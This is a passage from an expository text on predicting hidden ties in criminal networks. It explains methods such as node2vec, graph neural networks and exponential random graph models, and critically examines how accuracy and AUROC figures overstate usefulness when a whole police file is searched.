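Preferential attachment, the product of two people's degrees, was the best single feature. Adding the hub index, which is the number of shared contacts divided by the smaller of the two degrees, improved the result, and a third feature made little difference. The final AUROC was 0.968, but it came mostly from preferential attachment, and the negatives were random pairs. Aiyappa and colleagues showed in 2024 that this kind of test greatly inflates preferential attachment's score, so the 0.968 is weak evidence that the model could identify which people know each other.

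Budur and colleagues also tried drawing negatives only from pairs two steps apart, and found that this made the classifier "really accurate". They took this as reassurance that random negatives do not exaggerate performance. But this choice of negatives may itself explain the accuracy. Two people two steps apart always share a contact, so any pair in that training set without a shared contact must be a true tie. A classifier that learned this rule would do well in the test but be useless on the full network, where almost no pair shares a contact.

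To imitate hidden ties, Budur and colleagues then deleted between 5% and 50% of the ties and trained a new model on each damaged network. As they deleted more, the models became worse at classifying the pairs in the damaged network but better at finding the deleted ties. They attributed this to overfitting, meaning that a model trained on a fuller network learns its details too closely, and suggested that pruning ties could help to find hidden ones. However, each level of deletion produced a different network and a different set of hidden ties, so the results come from different tests. Removing records also cannot add information about who knows whom, so this experiment does not justify an agency discarding ties.

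### Turning positions into vectors with node2vec

A researcher can have a program learn features instead of choosing them by hand. The program represents each person's position in the network as a list of numbers (a vector), called an embedding. Grover and Leskovec (2016) introduced one such method, *node2vec*, which researchers later used to study criminal networks.

The program begins by taking several random walks from each person in the five-person file. Starting from Ana, it picks one of her ties at random, moves to the person at the other end, and repeats the process from there. One walk might visit Ana, Carla, Davi and Elena.

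Two settings, $p$ and $q$, control how the walks move. Suppose a walk has just gone from Ana to Carla, whose contacts are Ana, Bruno and Davi. Going back to Ana has weight $1/p$. Moving to Bruno, who also has a tie to Ana, has weight 1. Moving to Davi, who has no tie to her, has weight $1/q$. With $p=1$ and $q=0.5$, the weights are 1, 1 and 2, so the walk moves to Davi half the time. Raising $q$ to 2 reduces this to a fifth of the time, so the walk tends to stay close to Ana.

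Grover and Leskovec showed the effect on a network of 77 characters from *Les Misérables*, with a tie between each pair who appear together. At $q=0.5$, characters from the same subplot had similar vectors. At $q=2$, characters had similar vectors if they played similar roles, such as connecting one subplot to another.

The next step comes from language processing, where programs learn the meaning of a word from the words around it. Node2vec treats each walk as a sentence and each person as a word. It gives every person $u$ a vector $f(u)$ and adjusts the vectors so that they predict who appears near whom on the walks. The predicted chance of finding $v$ near $u$ is

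$$\Pr(v\mid u)=\frac{\exp\big(f(u)\cdot f(v)\big)}{\sum_{w}\exp\big(f(u)\cdot f(w)\big)}$$

where the dot product $f(u)\cdot f(v)$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. People who often appear close together on the walks therefore get vectors with a large dot product.

A classifier needs one vector for each pair, not for each person. Grover and Leskovec considered four ways to combine two vectors. The table applies them to invented two-number vectors, (0.8, −0.5) for Ana and (0.6, −0.4) for Davi:

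| Method | Calculation for each entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Add the two numbers and halve the sum | (0.70, −0.45) |
| Product (Hadamard) | Multiply the two numbers | (0.48, 0.20) |
| L1 | Take the size of the difference | (0.20, 0.10) |
| L2 | Square the difference | (0.04, 0.01) |

Multiplying two people's vectors element by element usually works best, probably because logistic regression then computes a weighted version of their dot product, which node2vec has already tuned to show who belongs near whom.

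With averages, the total splits into one part that depends only on Ana and one that depends only on Davi, so the classifier can learn that Ana tends to have ties, but not that she is a better match for Davi than for Elena. Preferential attachment has the same limitation because it also gives each person one number regardless of the partner.

### Recovering hidden ties in Spain and Brazil

The most extensive test of node2vec on criminal networks is by Lopes and colleagues (2022). They used the Spanish and Brazilian corruption networks and the Brazilian Federal Police network of 23,666 people. All the data were historical, and the experiments were not part of a live investigation.

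The test set consisted of 10% of the ties in each network, which were hidden, and the same number of random false pairs. node2vec, run on the remaining 90% of ties, represented each person with 256 numbers, using ten walks from each person, a walk length of 5, and both $p$ and $q$ set to 1. A logistic classifier was then trained on the remaining ties and an equal number of false pairs. The results are averages over ten repetitions of this process.

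The product was the best way to combine vectors in all three networks. With it, the classifier correctly classified about 98% of the test pairs in the Spanish network, 96% in the Brazilian corruption network and 87% in the police network, compared with 50% for guessing. Two other embedding methods, LINE and Mercator, always did worse.

The two highest figures are due in large part to the rule that ties everyone in a scandal to everyone else. As with the Montagna meetings, two people whose tie is hidden still have ties to most of the same participants. In the 47-person Brazilian scandal, they would have about 36 contacts in common even with 10% of all ties removed. Counting common neighbours would easily find such a tie, and without that comparison it is hard to say how much node2vec added.

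Lopes and colleagues noticed this redundancy themselves. When they computed the vectors from only some of the remaining ties, accuracy on the corruption networks barely changed beyond about 60% of the ties, but on the police network it kept rising as they added more. The 87% is therefore the more relevant figure for an investigator, although half the test pairs were true ties, so it does not measure the precision of a search through the whole database. Because the false pairs were random, the classifier could also get some pairs right by recognising well-connected people, as in the Budur experiment.

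### Predicting future ties

Lopes and colleagues knew when each scandal in the corruption networks occurred, so they could build the network up to a given year, train on it, and try to predict later ties. The Spanish data cover 437 scandals from 1989 to 2018, and the Brazilian data run from 1987 to 2014.

Predicting future ties was harder than recovering deleted ones. In Spain, accuracy exceeded 80% for most of the cut-off years. In Brazil, it was no better than guessing for years before 2003 and about 65% afterwards. Lopes and colleagues concluded that results from recovering deleted ties may not carry over to networks that change with time. Predicting future ties is a better test in one respect. When a tie is deleted at random from a known scandal, the two people may still share dozens of contacts from that scandal, whereas people who will be linked by a new scandal do not yet share the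 contacts it will create.

The test included only ties between people already in the network. Most people in these data appear in a single scandal, so the method could at best predict new partnerships among the minority who offend again.

The Brazilian result has another weakness. For each country, Lopes and colleagues reported the method of combining two people's vectors that gave the highest mean accuracy, and for Brazil that method was averaging them. As the formula shows, a logistic classifier that uses averaged vectors cannot judge how well two particular people match. The 65% therefore reflects some ability to identify politicians who would gain new partners, but not to predict who those partners would be.

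### Labelling a tie as criminal or innocent

Lopes and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict, from the network alone, whether officers had labelled a tie in the federal police network as criminal, mixed or non-criminal. It used the nearest-neighbour method, which finds the training tie with the most similar vector and copies its label. They trained it on 90% of the ties and tested it on the other 10%.

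The classifier labelled 74% of the ties correctly, compared with 54% if it had labelled every tie as criminal. The last column below shows the estimated number of errors if the same rates held for all 17,827 labelled ties.

| Officers' label | Share of ties | Correctly labelled | Implied errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | 54% | 81% | about 1,800 |
| Mixed | 22% | 55% | about 1,800 |
| Non-criminal | 24% | 77% | about 1,000 |

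The last row matters most to people who were not involved in the crime. The classifier labels 23% of non-criminal ties as criminal or mixed. If a suspect's sister is connected to him only as family, that error would make her look like an accomplice in a police file.

The method makes this kind of error likely. The sister's tie to her brother will often resemble his ties to other people, because he is in each pair. If those ties are criminal, the classifier may label hers criminal too, without considering anything she has done.

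The classifier mislabelled mixed ties as criminal more often than as non-criminal. Lopes and colleagues considered this suitable, because a mixed tie always involves a possible crime. But an analyst who sees only the label "criminal" would not know that some of the contact is innocent. If two brothers under investigation speak every day about their parents, the analyst could read each call as evidence of a conspiracy.

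All these figures measure agreement with the officers' labels. If officers had wrongly classed a friendship as criminal, a classifier that repeated their mistake would count as correct.

Lopes and colleagues also tried to predict the total sum exchanged between each pair in the money-laundering case, using only the pattern of ties. For each pair, they took the logarithms of the amounts for the six most similar ties in the training data and used the average as the prediction. The predictions explained about 64% of the variation in these logarithms, so they could help to rank pairs by the sum exchanged but would often be far off for a single pair.

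### Graph neural networks and newly added people

Node2vec stores a separate vector for each person. If police intercept a call between Elena and Farid, who was not in the file before, Farid has no vector. An analyst has to run the walks again, which can change everyone else's vector, so the classifier also needs retraining.

A graph neural network learns a rule for computing vectors instead. Each person $x$ starts with a list of known facts $h_x$, such as age, number of convictions or degree. The network then combines that list with the average of their contacts' lists. A common form of the rule is

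$$h_x^{\text{new}}=\sigma\Big(W_1h_x+W_2\,\frac{1}{k_x}\sum_{z\in\Gamma(x)}h_z\Big)$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of weights and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. After one round, Farid's vector contains information about Elena. After two, it also contains information about Davi. Training adjusts the weights to make the final predictions as accurate as possible, whereas node2vec produces its vectors without reference to the task.

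The weights are the same for everyone, so the analyst can apply them to Farid as soon as he has a tie. Lopes and colleagues suggested trying graph neural networks next because these models can handle new people and use facts about people and ties.

The rule relies on recorded ties, but 20.6% of owners in the offshore records had none apart from the hidden one. Bingham proved that no method relying on the network alone can tell these owners apart. Swapping two people who have no ties leaves the network unchanged, so every such method must give them the same score. The graph neural network scored 0.500 for these owners and between 0.67 and 0.87 for the others, depending on how many ties they had.

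Facts from outside the network can tell two such people apart, but they helped little here. Matching names across the records could recover about 7% of cases, and some of those matches were coincidences between people with common names. Bingham's result applies to any police file that lists a suspect with no recorded contacts.

### Burglars and burglaries

*Inductive and transductive link prediction for criminal network analysis* (Ahmadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tests link prediction on burglary data in two situations. In the transductive situation, both members of a pair are already in the network. In the inductive one, a new case has just arrived and must be connected to earlier ones. Some of the researchers work for Israel Police, and the data probably came from that force, since a script in the project's code refers to Israeli burglaries.

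The reported accuracy was 68.5% for predicting which offenders would commit a burglary together, 75.83% for linking existing burglary cases to each other, and up to 74.8% for linking new ones. The small gap between the last two figures suggests that new cases need not be much harder to link than existing ones.

The word "accuracy" may be wrong for the burglary results. The sample runs published with the code, *criminal link prediction* (Ahmadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), produced scores of 0.758 and 0.747, both labelled as AUROCs. If the published percentages are the same measure, the classifier ranked a true pair above a false one about three times in four. Accuracy is the share of its decisions that were correct, which also depends on where an analyst set the threshold.

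The written reports may hold better clues than the network. *Crime linkage based on textual Hebrew police reports* (2020) extracted patterns of behaviour from a large set of Israel Police burglary reports. It then trained a Siamese neural network, which processes two reports with identical weights and compares the results, to recognise burglaries by the same criminals. The AUROC was above 0.9. The two burglary studies used different tests, so the difference between 0.9 and 0.75 does not show which source is more informative. But a method that uses the text of the reports can connect a crime to an earlier one even when they have no recorded suspect in common.

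### Reinforcement learning on very small networks

Most criminal networks have too few ties to train a large model. Lim, Abdullah and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Link Prediction in Criminal Networks Using the Deep Reinforcement Learning Technique*, tried to get round this with the approach behind AlphaGo Zero, a program that mastered the board game Go by playing against itself. Their model repeatedly adds likely ties to a damaged network, scores the outcome and adjusts itself. They compared it with gradient boosting of the kind Budur and colleagues had used, on three cocaine-smuggling groups:

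| Group | People | Gradient boosting (AUROC) | Reinforcement learning (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juanes | 51 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Mambo | 62 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Jake | 22 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

The comparison with Go is imperfect because no rule determines whether two smugglers know each other. A Go program can learn from games against itself because the rules establish who won each one. Lim and colleagues instead compared the rebuilt network with the original, undamaged one after each simulation and adjusted the model to reduce the error. They also describe continuing until the AUROC was acceptable. If the comparisons included the ties used for the final test, the model had access to the answers. In a real investigation, there is no undamaged network to compare with.

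*Indexed Metrics for Link Prediction in Graph Analytics* (Lim, Abdullah and colleagues, 2020) reports a later experiment that added personal information. It used the Caviar network, which records a drug-importing group over 11 successive periods. The researchers trained two models on ten periods and predicted the eleventh. One model used four of the usual similarity scores, and the other weighted those scores by people's criminal records and education level, so a shared contact counted for more or less depending on that contact's history.

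The AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.74. The network had at most 42 people at the final stage, and the simpler model made only five more wrong predictions than the weighted one, so a few pairs could account for the improvement. An earlier model by the same group scored 0.78 without any personal information, on what appears to be a smaller version of the data. These results are weak grounds for marking people as likely accomplices because of their contacts' schooling or convictions.

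### Predicting whole groups

A more recent approach predicts groups instead of pairs. In the 2026 experiments on five terrorist networks and a London gang, Boudourides also tested CHESHIRE, a neural network that scores a set of people at once. The hidden groups were sets of people who were all tied to each other, and the negatives were random sets of the same sizes.

CHESHIRE's AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.85. Averaging the Adamic-Adar scores of all the pairs in a set gave AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.71, and CHESHIRE did better on every network. The gain ranged from about 0.04 on the network behind the Christmas Eve bombings to about 0.14 on the nine-person network behind the 2005 Bali bombing.

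These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones for single ties, because finding a missing group is a different task from finding a missing pair. An investigator who wants to know whether two men have met can start with the simple score. The neural network is more relevant to working out who belonged to the same cell, though with nine people in the file, an officer could also check the candidates by hand.

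## What the accuracy figures mean

The classifier that Lopes and colleagues tested on the Brazilian police network classified about 87% of its test pairs correctly, but half of those pairs had a tie. In a search of the whole file, perhaps one candidate pair in 78,000 would have a tie, so nearly all the ties the classifier predicted would be wrong.

### From accuracy to precision

A predicted tie is a true positive if the tie exists and a false positive if it does not. Recall is the share of hidden ties that the classifier finds. The false-positive rate is the share of pairs without a tie that the classifier flags as tied. Precision is the share of predicted ties that are real.

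Precision also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all candidate pairs that are really connected. Write $r$ for recall, $f$ for the false-positive rate and $\pi$ for the base rate. Among $N$ candidate pairs, $\pi N$ have a tie, and the classifier finds $r\pi N$ of them. The other $(1-\pi)N$ pairs have no tie, and it flags $f(1-\pi)N$ of those. So

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

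Recall is calculated only from pairs with a tie, and the false-positive rate only from pairs without one, so both can stay the same however rare ties are. Precision depends on both kinds of pair, so if those two rates stay the same, it falls as ties become rarer. With recall $r=0.87$ and false-positive rate $f=0.13$, precision is 87% if half the pairs have a tie, but 40% if there are ten pairs without a tie for each pair with one.

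### Searching the whole police file

The police network has 23,666 people, who form about 280 million pairs. Lopes and colleagues counted 35,930 ties between them. Suppose the file is missing 3,593 ties, a tenth of the known number, and the classifier correctly classifies 87% of pairs with a tie and 87% of those without one.

It would find about 3,126 of the hidden ties, but it would also flag 13% of the pairs with no tie, or about 36.4 million pairs. Precision would be near 0.009%, or one real tie in roughly 11,600 flags. The average person in the file has three recorded ties and would gain about 3,000 false ones. An officer who spent a minute on each flag would need some 300 years of full-time work to check them all. For half the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 13% to about 1 in 90,000.

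The same calculation for the two corruption networks, again with a tenth of the ties hidden and errors split evenly, gives much better results:

| Network | Candidate pairs | Hidden ties | Accuracy in the test | Hidden ties found | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian corruption | 78,000 | 355 | 96% | 341 | 3,100 | 9.9% |
| Spanish corruption | 3.6 million | 2,755 | 98% | 2,700 | 72,000 | 3.6% |
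| Brazilian police | 280 million | 3,593 | 87% | 3,126 | 36.4 million | 0.009% |

The classifier was more accurate on the Spanish network than on the Brazilian corruption network, but its precision would be lower there because the network is larger. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of people, while the number of ties usually grows much more slowly, so ties make up a smaller share of the pairs in a larger network.

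The problem is much smaller in a very small network. The network behind the 2005 Bali bombing, one of those Boudourides used, has nine people, 36 pairs and 15 ties. If five of the ties were hidden, leaving 26 candidate pairs, about 61% of the ties predicted by a classifier with the same 87% accuracy would be real.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Lopes and colleagues did not search the whole file, and nobody knows how many ties it is missing, so these precision figures are calculated from an assumed number. Even if police had missed as many ties as they recorded, which is ten times the number assumed, precision would be only about 0.09%.

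The even split of errors matters more. The 87% is an average over pairs with and without a tie, so a classifier that found 74% of the ties and never flagged a pair without one would have the same accuracy, but with perfect precision.

The test was too small to show whether most flags in a full search would be right, and even a perfect result on the non-ties would not have settled it. Its ten repetitions used about 36,000 random non-ties in total. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 in 90,000 non-ties would probably make no mistakes on that many, but one that wrongly flags 1 in 36,000 could easily make none either.

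### Why a high AUROC can hide a useless list

AUROC does not depend on where the analyst sets the threshold, but it can be just as misleading. If 100,000 unconnected pairs in the police network scored higher than all 3,593 hidden ties, and every other unconnected pair scored lower, the AUROC would be 0.9996. But an officer who checked the 100,000 highest-scoring pairs would find no hidden ties.

Some researchers still prefer AUROC for sparse networks. *Spatiotemporal Link Formation Prediction in Social Learning Networks Using Graph Neural Networks* (2026), which predicts contacts between students, uses it instead of accuracy on the grounds that it is robust when ties are rare. AUROC does not depend on the base rate, which helps when comparing methods across networks. But the share of flags that are wrong does depend on the base rate, so AUROC does not show it. *Drug-disease networks and drug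 repurposing* (2025) also reports AUROC, but warns that a method can make many wrong predictions alongside the right ones without changing it much.

### Raising the threshold

A list of 36 million leads is too long for detectives to use. An analyst can shorten it by predicting a tie only for pairs with very high scores, which removes false flags but also loses real ties. The table shows how this tradeoff might look in the police network. The recall figures after the first row are invented, because the actual figures would depend on how the classifier ranks the pairs.

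| False-positive rate | Recall | Hidden ties found | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 87% | 3,126 | 36.4 million | 0.009% |
| 1% | 60% | 2,156 | 2.8 million | 0.08% |
| 0.1% | 40% | 1,437 | 280,000 | 0.5% |
| 0.01% | 20% | 719 | 28,000 | 2.5% |
| 0.001% | 10% | 359 | 2,800 | 11% |

In the last row, the false-positive rate is 1 in 100,000 and recall is 10%, so only about one flag in nine is right. For half the flags to be right at that recall, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 780,000. If recall had stayed at 87%, a rate of 1 in 90,000 would have been enough.

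False flags take time to check, and too many of them may also lead people to start ignoring real alarms, as *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) notes about rare events in general.

### Reading only the top of the list

An analyst with time to check 100 pairs can take the 100 with the highest scores. Even if all of them were right, the analyst would miss about 97% of the hidden ties, but that may be acceptable to a unit that only wants good leads. In the Oversize case, recorded ties were far more common among the pairs with the most shared contacts, so the top of a list can be much more accurate than the rest.

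The agency therefore needs to know the precision among the pairs it would check. It cannot work this out from accuracy or AUROC, because both depend mostly on how the method scores the millions of pairs that nobody will check.

Bi, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistency among evaluation metrics in link prediction*, support this kind of measure in some cases. They proved that precision, recall, accuracy and four similar measures always rank methods in the same order if every method predicts the same number of ties. Changing that number can change the order, so they advise against these measures when the number is arbitrary, but consider them appropriate when it has a practical meaning. Their example is a shop that recommends eight products to each customer. The number also has a practical meaning for a police unit that can check 100 pairs.

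To measure precision at the top of the list, a researcher has to hide some ties and then rank all the candidate pairs, not just a sample. Suppose a suspect's real contact ranks 1,000th among the 23,665 other people in the police network. Nobody would check that far down the list, but a test that compared the contact with only 20 people chosen at random would rank the contact first about 42% of the time.

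Testing against a small sample of alternatives can also change which method looks best. Yu and Ha (2026), in *Back to All-Entity Ranking*, compared six models that predict what a user will interact with next on sites such as Wikipedia and Reddit. They ranked the true answer first against 20 random alternatives and then against every possible one. On three of the four datasets, at least two models swapped places between the two tests. On Wikipedia, adding a record of each user's past interactions to one model appeared to help slightly in the small test but made the model worse in the full one. The study didn't involve crime data, but the problem comes from the sampling, so it would affect tests on police data too.

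### Keeping only pairs with shared contacts

Another way to shorten the list is to consider only pairs of people who share a contact. Suppose a million pairs in the police network do, and they include 60% of the hidden ties. If the classifier's error rates stayed the same, it would find about 1,900 ties and wrongly flag about 130,000 pairs. Precision would be 1.4%, over 150 times higher than when searching every pair. In practice, precision would probably be lower, because unconnected people who share a contact look more like real partners than random strangers do.

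This restriction means the classifier never considers the other 40% of hidden ties, and the share lost varies widely between networks. *Evaluating link prediction* (Kalyani, Mathi and Sett, 2025) removed a tenth of the ties from 15 networks and measured how far apart the nodes they had joined then were. The two nodes still had a shared contact for 12% of the removed ties in a network of internet routers, 64% in a power grid, 66% among students messaging each other, and 100% among people at a conference. An agency cannot tell where its own hidden ties fall in this range. If members of a covert network avoid having contacts in common, the restriction would exclude the ties that police most want to find.

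### Ties that are easy to restore

Tests also overstate a method's accuracy when the hidden ties are unusually easy to find. In the corruption networks, for example, after a researcher removes the tie between two people, both are still linked to nearly all the other participants in their scandal.

A fairer test would hide a whole case and every tie that exists only because of it. In the experiments on covert groups, Boudourides similarly hid each group along with the ties that would have revealed it.

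Kalyani and colleagues found a milder version of the same effect in ordinary networks. In nine networks with dated ties, they compared randomly removed ties with ties that formed later. Among the students, 66% of the removed ties joined people with a shared contact, compared with 50% of the new ones. On an online forum, the shares were 59% and 44%. Testing on removed ties therefore makes shared contacts look more useful for predicting future ties than they are.

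However, future ties are not always harder to predict. When Kalyani and colleagues compared true ties and non-ties at the same distance, most methods did better on future ties than on removed ones, unlike in the corruption networks. The methods' ranking also changed a great deal between the two tasks, so an agency looking for hidden ties should not choose a method because it predicts future ties well.

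Accuracy also depends on whose ties are hidden. *Rethinking Sampling Strategy in Link Prediction* (Bi, Deng and colleagues, 2026) varied which ties were hidden in 45 networks and found that eight methods generally did best when the hidden ties involved well-connected people. If police mostly miss the ties of people with few recorded contacts, a test on randomly hidden ties will overstate the methods' accuracy.

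### Non-ties that are easy to reject

Random non-ties are a fair sample of the whole file, so they can be used to estimate how many false flags a full search would produce. But they are a poor guide to accuracy at the top of the list, because most random pairs rank far below it.

The Brazilian police network is an extreme case. Its largest connected part has only 8,894 of the 23,666 people. Since no other part is larger, at least 65% of all pairs have no chain of ties between them. A classifier can reject many of these pairs easily, but it is much harder to distinguish a trafficker's partner from the trafficker's cousin, who may know all the same people.

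Node2vec rose from 17th to 5th of the 26 methods when Aiyappa and colleagues matched the non-ties to the true ties by degree, the same change that sharply lowered preferential attachment's score. This is somewhat reassuring about the Brazilian study, which used node2vec, because it suggests that the method learns more than who has many ties.

A stricter test uses non-ties chosen to be hard to distinguish from true ties. *Evaluating Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction* (2023) introduced such a test, called HeaRT. It creates non-ties by replacing one of the two nodes in each true tie with a plausible alternative, chosen using measures such as shared contacts. A police version would compare a suspect's real partner with other people who seem likely to be that suspect's partners.

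Measured accuracy falls sharply under this test. *TGSBM* (2026) reports that LPFormer, a leading neural network, fell from 65.42 to 9.90 on Pubmed, a network of medical papers that cite each other. These figures are the average of one divided by the rank of the true answer, multiplied by 100, so the drop is roughly from ranking the true answer first or second to ranking it tenth. Simple scores such as common neighbours did even worse, and *TGSBM* describes this as complete failure. That description is too harsh, because the test picks its non-ties partly from pairs that the simple scores rate highly.

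HeaRT therefore probably underestimates how well a method would do on an ordinary list, while testing against random non-ties overestimates it. Ranking every candidate pair avoids having to choose which non-ties to test against.

### Researchers disagree about what to report

In *Link prediction using low-dimensional node embeddings*, Menand and Seshadhri (2024) argue that researchers should stop using AUROC for link prediction. Their experiments closely resemble the Brazilian one. They hid a fifth of the ties in each network, added an equal number of random non-ties, and trained a logistic classifier on the products of people's vectors.

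They then looked at the ten highest-scoring partners for each person. Their measure counts the hidden ties among those ten and divides by ten, or by the person's total number of hidden ties if that is smaller. A score of 1 is perfect. The averages were far lower than the AUROCs:

| Network | Method | AUROC | Average score for each person's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 bloggers | Resource allocation | 0.95 | 0.26 |
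| 10,000 bloggers | node2vec | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| 235,000 co-authors | Common neighbours | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| 235,000 co-authors | node2vec | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| 235,000 co-authors | BoostNE, another embedding | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Artificial network of 10,000 | node2vec | 0.98 | 0.23 |

In the co-author network, BoostNE had a higher AUROC than common neighbours but put almost no true partners in anyone's top ten. An agency that chose between the two by AUROC would have picked the one that was worse at shortlisting likely partners.

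The artificial network consists of 200 groups of 50 people, with ties placed at random inside each group. Once a method has worked out who belongs to which group, nothing in the data shows which of the remaining pairs have a tie, so even the best possible method would score only about 0.27. Node2vec's score of 0.23 is close to that limit. The example does show that a method with an AUROC of 0.98 can still produce mostly wrong lists, but the lists are wrong because the ties are unpredictable rather than because the method is weak.

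Menand and Seshadhri also offer a mathematical reason for the low scores. They proved that if a method scores pairs by the dot product of their vectors, the true partners can stand out for a fixed share of people only if the count of numbers in each vector grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. The proof applies to very large networks, so it does not show whether the 256 numbers per person in the Brazilian study were enough for 23,666 people.

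Bi, Jiao and colleagues ran 26 methods on 301 networks and found that most pairs of accuracy measures gave only moderately similar rankings of the methods. They recommend keeping AUROC but adding a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list, such as the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which summarises precision at every level of recall. They also warn that researchers who can choose among measures may report only the flattering ones.

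Kalyani and colleagues compared 58 methods, using up to ten non-ties for each true tie, and favour AUPR as the main summary. Their results show that a method with a good AUROC can still produce a poor short list. For pairs with a shared contact in the power grid, they ranked the methods by AUROC and by precision among the highest-scoring pairs. The two rankings agreed fairly well when there were equal numbers of ties and non-ties (correlation 0.56), but were essentially unrelated with ten non-ties per tie (−0.01). In the police network, the ratio would be far higher, at about 78,000 non-ties per tie.

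The right measure also depends on how an agency would use the list. A detective investigating one suspect needs to know how many of that suspect's top ten predicted partners are real, which is close to what Menand and Seshadhri measured. They accept that their measure may not be meaningful when the aim is to find any new tie, anywhere in the network. In the police example, the 3,593 hidden ties average only 0.3 per person, so if an analyst listed ten predicted partners for everyone, even a perfect method would get at most 3% of the entries right. A unit looking for the best leads in the whole file would do better with a single ranking of all pairs. *Hyperbolic Graph Embedders for Link Prediction and Topology Reconstruction* (2026) reports both precision for short lists drawn from the whole network and scores for each node's top ten.

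## When ties are missing for a reason

Most held-out tests delete ties at random, but police miss ties for particular reasons. Calderoni and colleagues point out that members of criminal organisations avoid the telephone, talk through intermediaries and use coded messages. Officers with limited time follow the people they already think are important. Every investigation also has a limit, such as the edge of a police district, even if the suspects' contacts continue beyond it. A method that easily recovers randomly deleted ties may do badly on ties missing for these reasons.

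### Missing at random and not at random

Statisticians classify missing data by what affects the chance that it is missing. Ties are missing *completely at random* if that chance is unrelated to the network, as when a clerk loses every tenth page of a call log. The usual held-out test simulates this case.

Ties are missing *at random*, in the technical sense, if the chance that a tie is missing depends only on things the file records. Januar and colleagues give the example of a drug courier, whose contacts are easier to observe than those of a secretive supplier. If the file lists everyone's role, and role explains the whole difference, an analyst can account for the difference by comparing couriers with couriers and suppliers with suppliers.

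Ties are missing *not at random* if the chance of a gap depends on something not recorded in the file, such as whether the tie exists. Suppose two suppliers stop phoning each other because they are planning a shipment together. The police then have no record of a call between them, just as they would if the two had never met.

Januar and colleagues think that covert networks rarely fit the middle category, "missing at random." The only existing example they give is link-tracing, in which researchers start with a few people, move on to those people's contacts, and so on. It qualifies only if the researchers learn all the ties of everyone they reach. Januar and colleagues consider "not at random" the safer assumption, although an analyst seldom knows what form the bias takes.

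Missing ties also tend to cluster. Someone who hides one meeting will probably hide others, and officers who ignore a person miss all of that person's ties. Januar and colleagues call this uneven attention a "spotlight" effect.

### Learning who was watched

If police tap the phones of ten people in a ring of 100, they can detect ties only in the 945 pairs that include at least one tapped person. If every pair has a 5% chance of being in contact, the taps pick up about 47 ties and miss about 200 among the other 4,005 pairs.

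A researcher now hides some of the 47 recorded ties and tests a classifier against random pairs with no recorded tie. The classifier can do well by predicting a tie whenever a pair includes a tapped person, and it can recognise most tapped people by their high degree. All the hidden ties include a tapped person, as do about 18% of the other pairs, so this rule has an AUROC of about 0.91. On the 200 ties that police really missed, the same rule has an AUROC of about 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

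A real classifier would also learn something about relationships, but this test cannot show how much because all its true ties come from the same taps. An agency that kept a list of whose phones it had tapped could run a fairer test using only pairs of tapped people, since it would have heard all their calls to each other on those phones.

He, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Link Prediction Accuracy on Real-World Networks Under Non-Uniform Missing Edge Patterns*, measured how accurately nine methods predict missing ties when records are biased. They removed ties from 250 networks in 20 different ways. One way followed long chains of contacts from a random starting point, which they suggest may resemble how criminal activity comes to light. AUROCs were slightly lower on these records for every method and almost every type of network.

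Bias did not always reduce accuracy. On social networks, the methods did better when the record kept all the ties among a selection of people than when it kept scattered ties from the whole network. A model that combined many scores came first in 109 of the 120 combinations of network type and sampling pattern, so it is a reasonable default for an analyst who does not know how the gaps arose. He and colleagues, however, always drew the ties for the final test at random from the whole network, so their results show how well the methods work from a biased record, but not how well they find the ties that the bias removed.

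### Estimating the probability of an unrecorded tie

An exponential random graph model (ERGM) is a statistical model of the whole network. It treats the recorded network as one of many that could have arisen, and estimates which patterns make a network more likely. An analyst uses it in four steps:

1. Choose some patterns to count, such as ties and triangles.
2. Give each pattern a weight. A positive weight on triangles makes networks with many triangles more probable.
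3. Adjust the weights until the model makes the recorded network as probable as possible.
4. Add an unrecorded tie to the network, see how each count changes, and convert the weighted changes to a probability.

If $s(G)$ is the list of counts for a network $G$ and $\theta$ is the list of weights, then

$$P(G)=\frac{\exp\big(\theta\cdot s(G)\big)}{\kappa(\theta)}$$

where $\kappa(\theta)$ adds up the top line for every possible network, so that the probabilities sum to 1. Ten people can form about 35 trillion different networks, so software usually has to approximate the weights. The fourth step is easier, because $\kappa$ cancels out when the analyst compares the network with a tie, $G^{+}$, to the same network without it, $G^{-}$:

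$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\theta\cdot\big(s(G^{+})-s(G^{-})\big)$$

This example applies two invented weights to the five-person file, −2 for each tie and 1.5 for each triangle. A tie between Ana and Davi would add one tie and one triangle, because both know Carla. The total is −0.5, which gives a probability of 38%. A tie between Bruno and Elena would add no triangle, so the total is −2 and the probability is 12%.

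With only these two counts, the model ranks pairs exactly as the common-neighbours method does, since each shared contact produces one triangle. In practice, researchers usually give each further shared contact a smaller bonus, which makes the model more stable. Unlike that method, the model gives a probability and can include other facts. When Januar and colleagues fitted a model to the London gang, they found that a shared birthplace multiplied the odds of a tie by about 2.3, while each extra year of age difference cut them by about 16%, other things being equal.

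As with a classifier, the probabilities will usually be too low if the analyst treats every blank in the file as a real absence.

### Hiding the ties of well-connected people

Boudourides tested an ERGM and Adamic-Adar on the five terrorist networks and the London gang. Each trial again hid about 30% of the groups, where a group could be as small as one tied pair. In one version, every group was equally likely to be hidden. In the other, groups with well-connected members were more likely to be hidden, to imitate the concealment of central figures. The table shows average AUROCs over ten trials, with standard deviations in brackets where Boudourides reports them.

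| Network | People | Adamic-Adar, random hiding | ERGM, random hiding | ERGM, degree-biased hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bali bombing, 2005 | 9 | 0.900 | 0.841 (0.225) | 0.912 (0.094) |
| Australian embassy bombing, 2004 | 10 | 0.783 | 0.859 (0.107) | 0.838 (0.239) |
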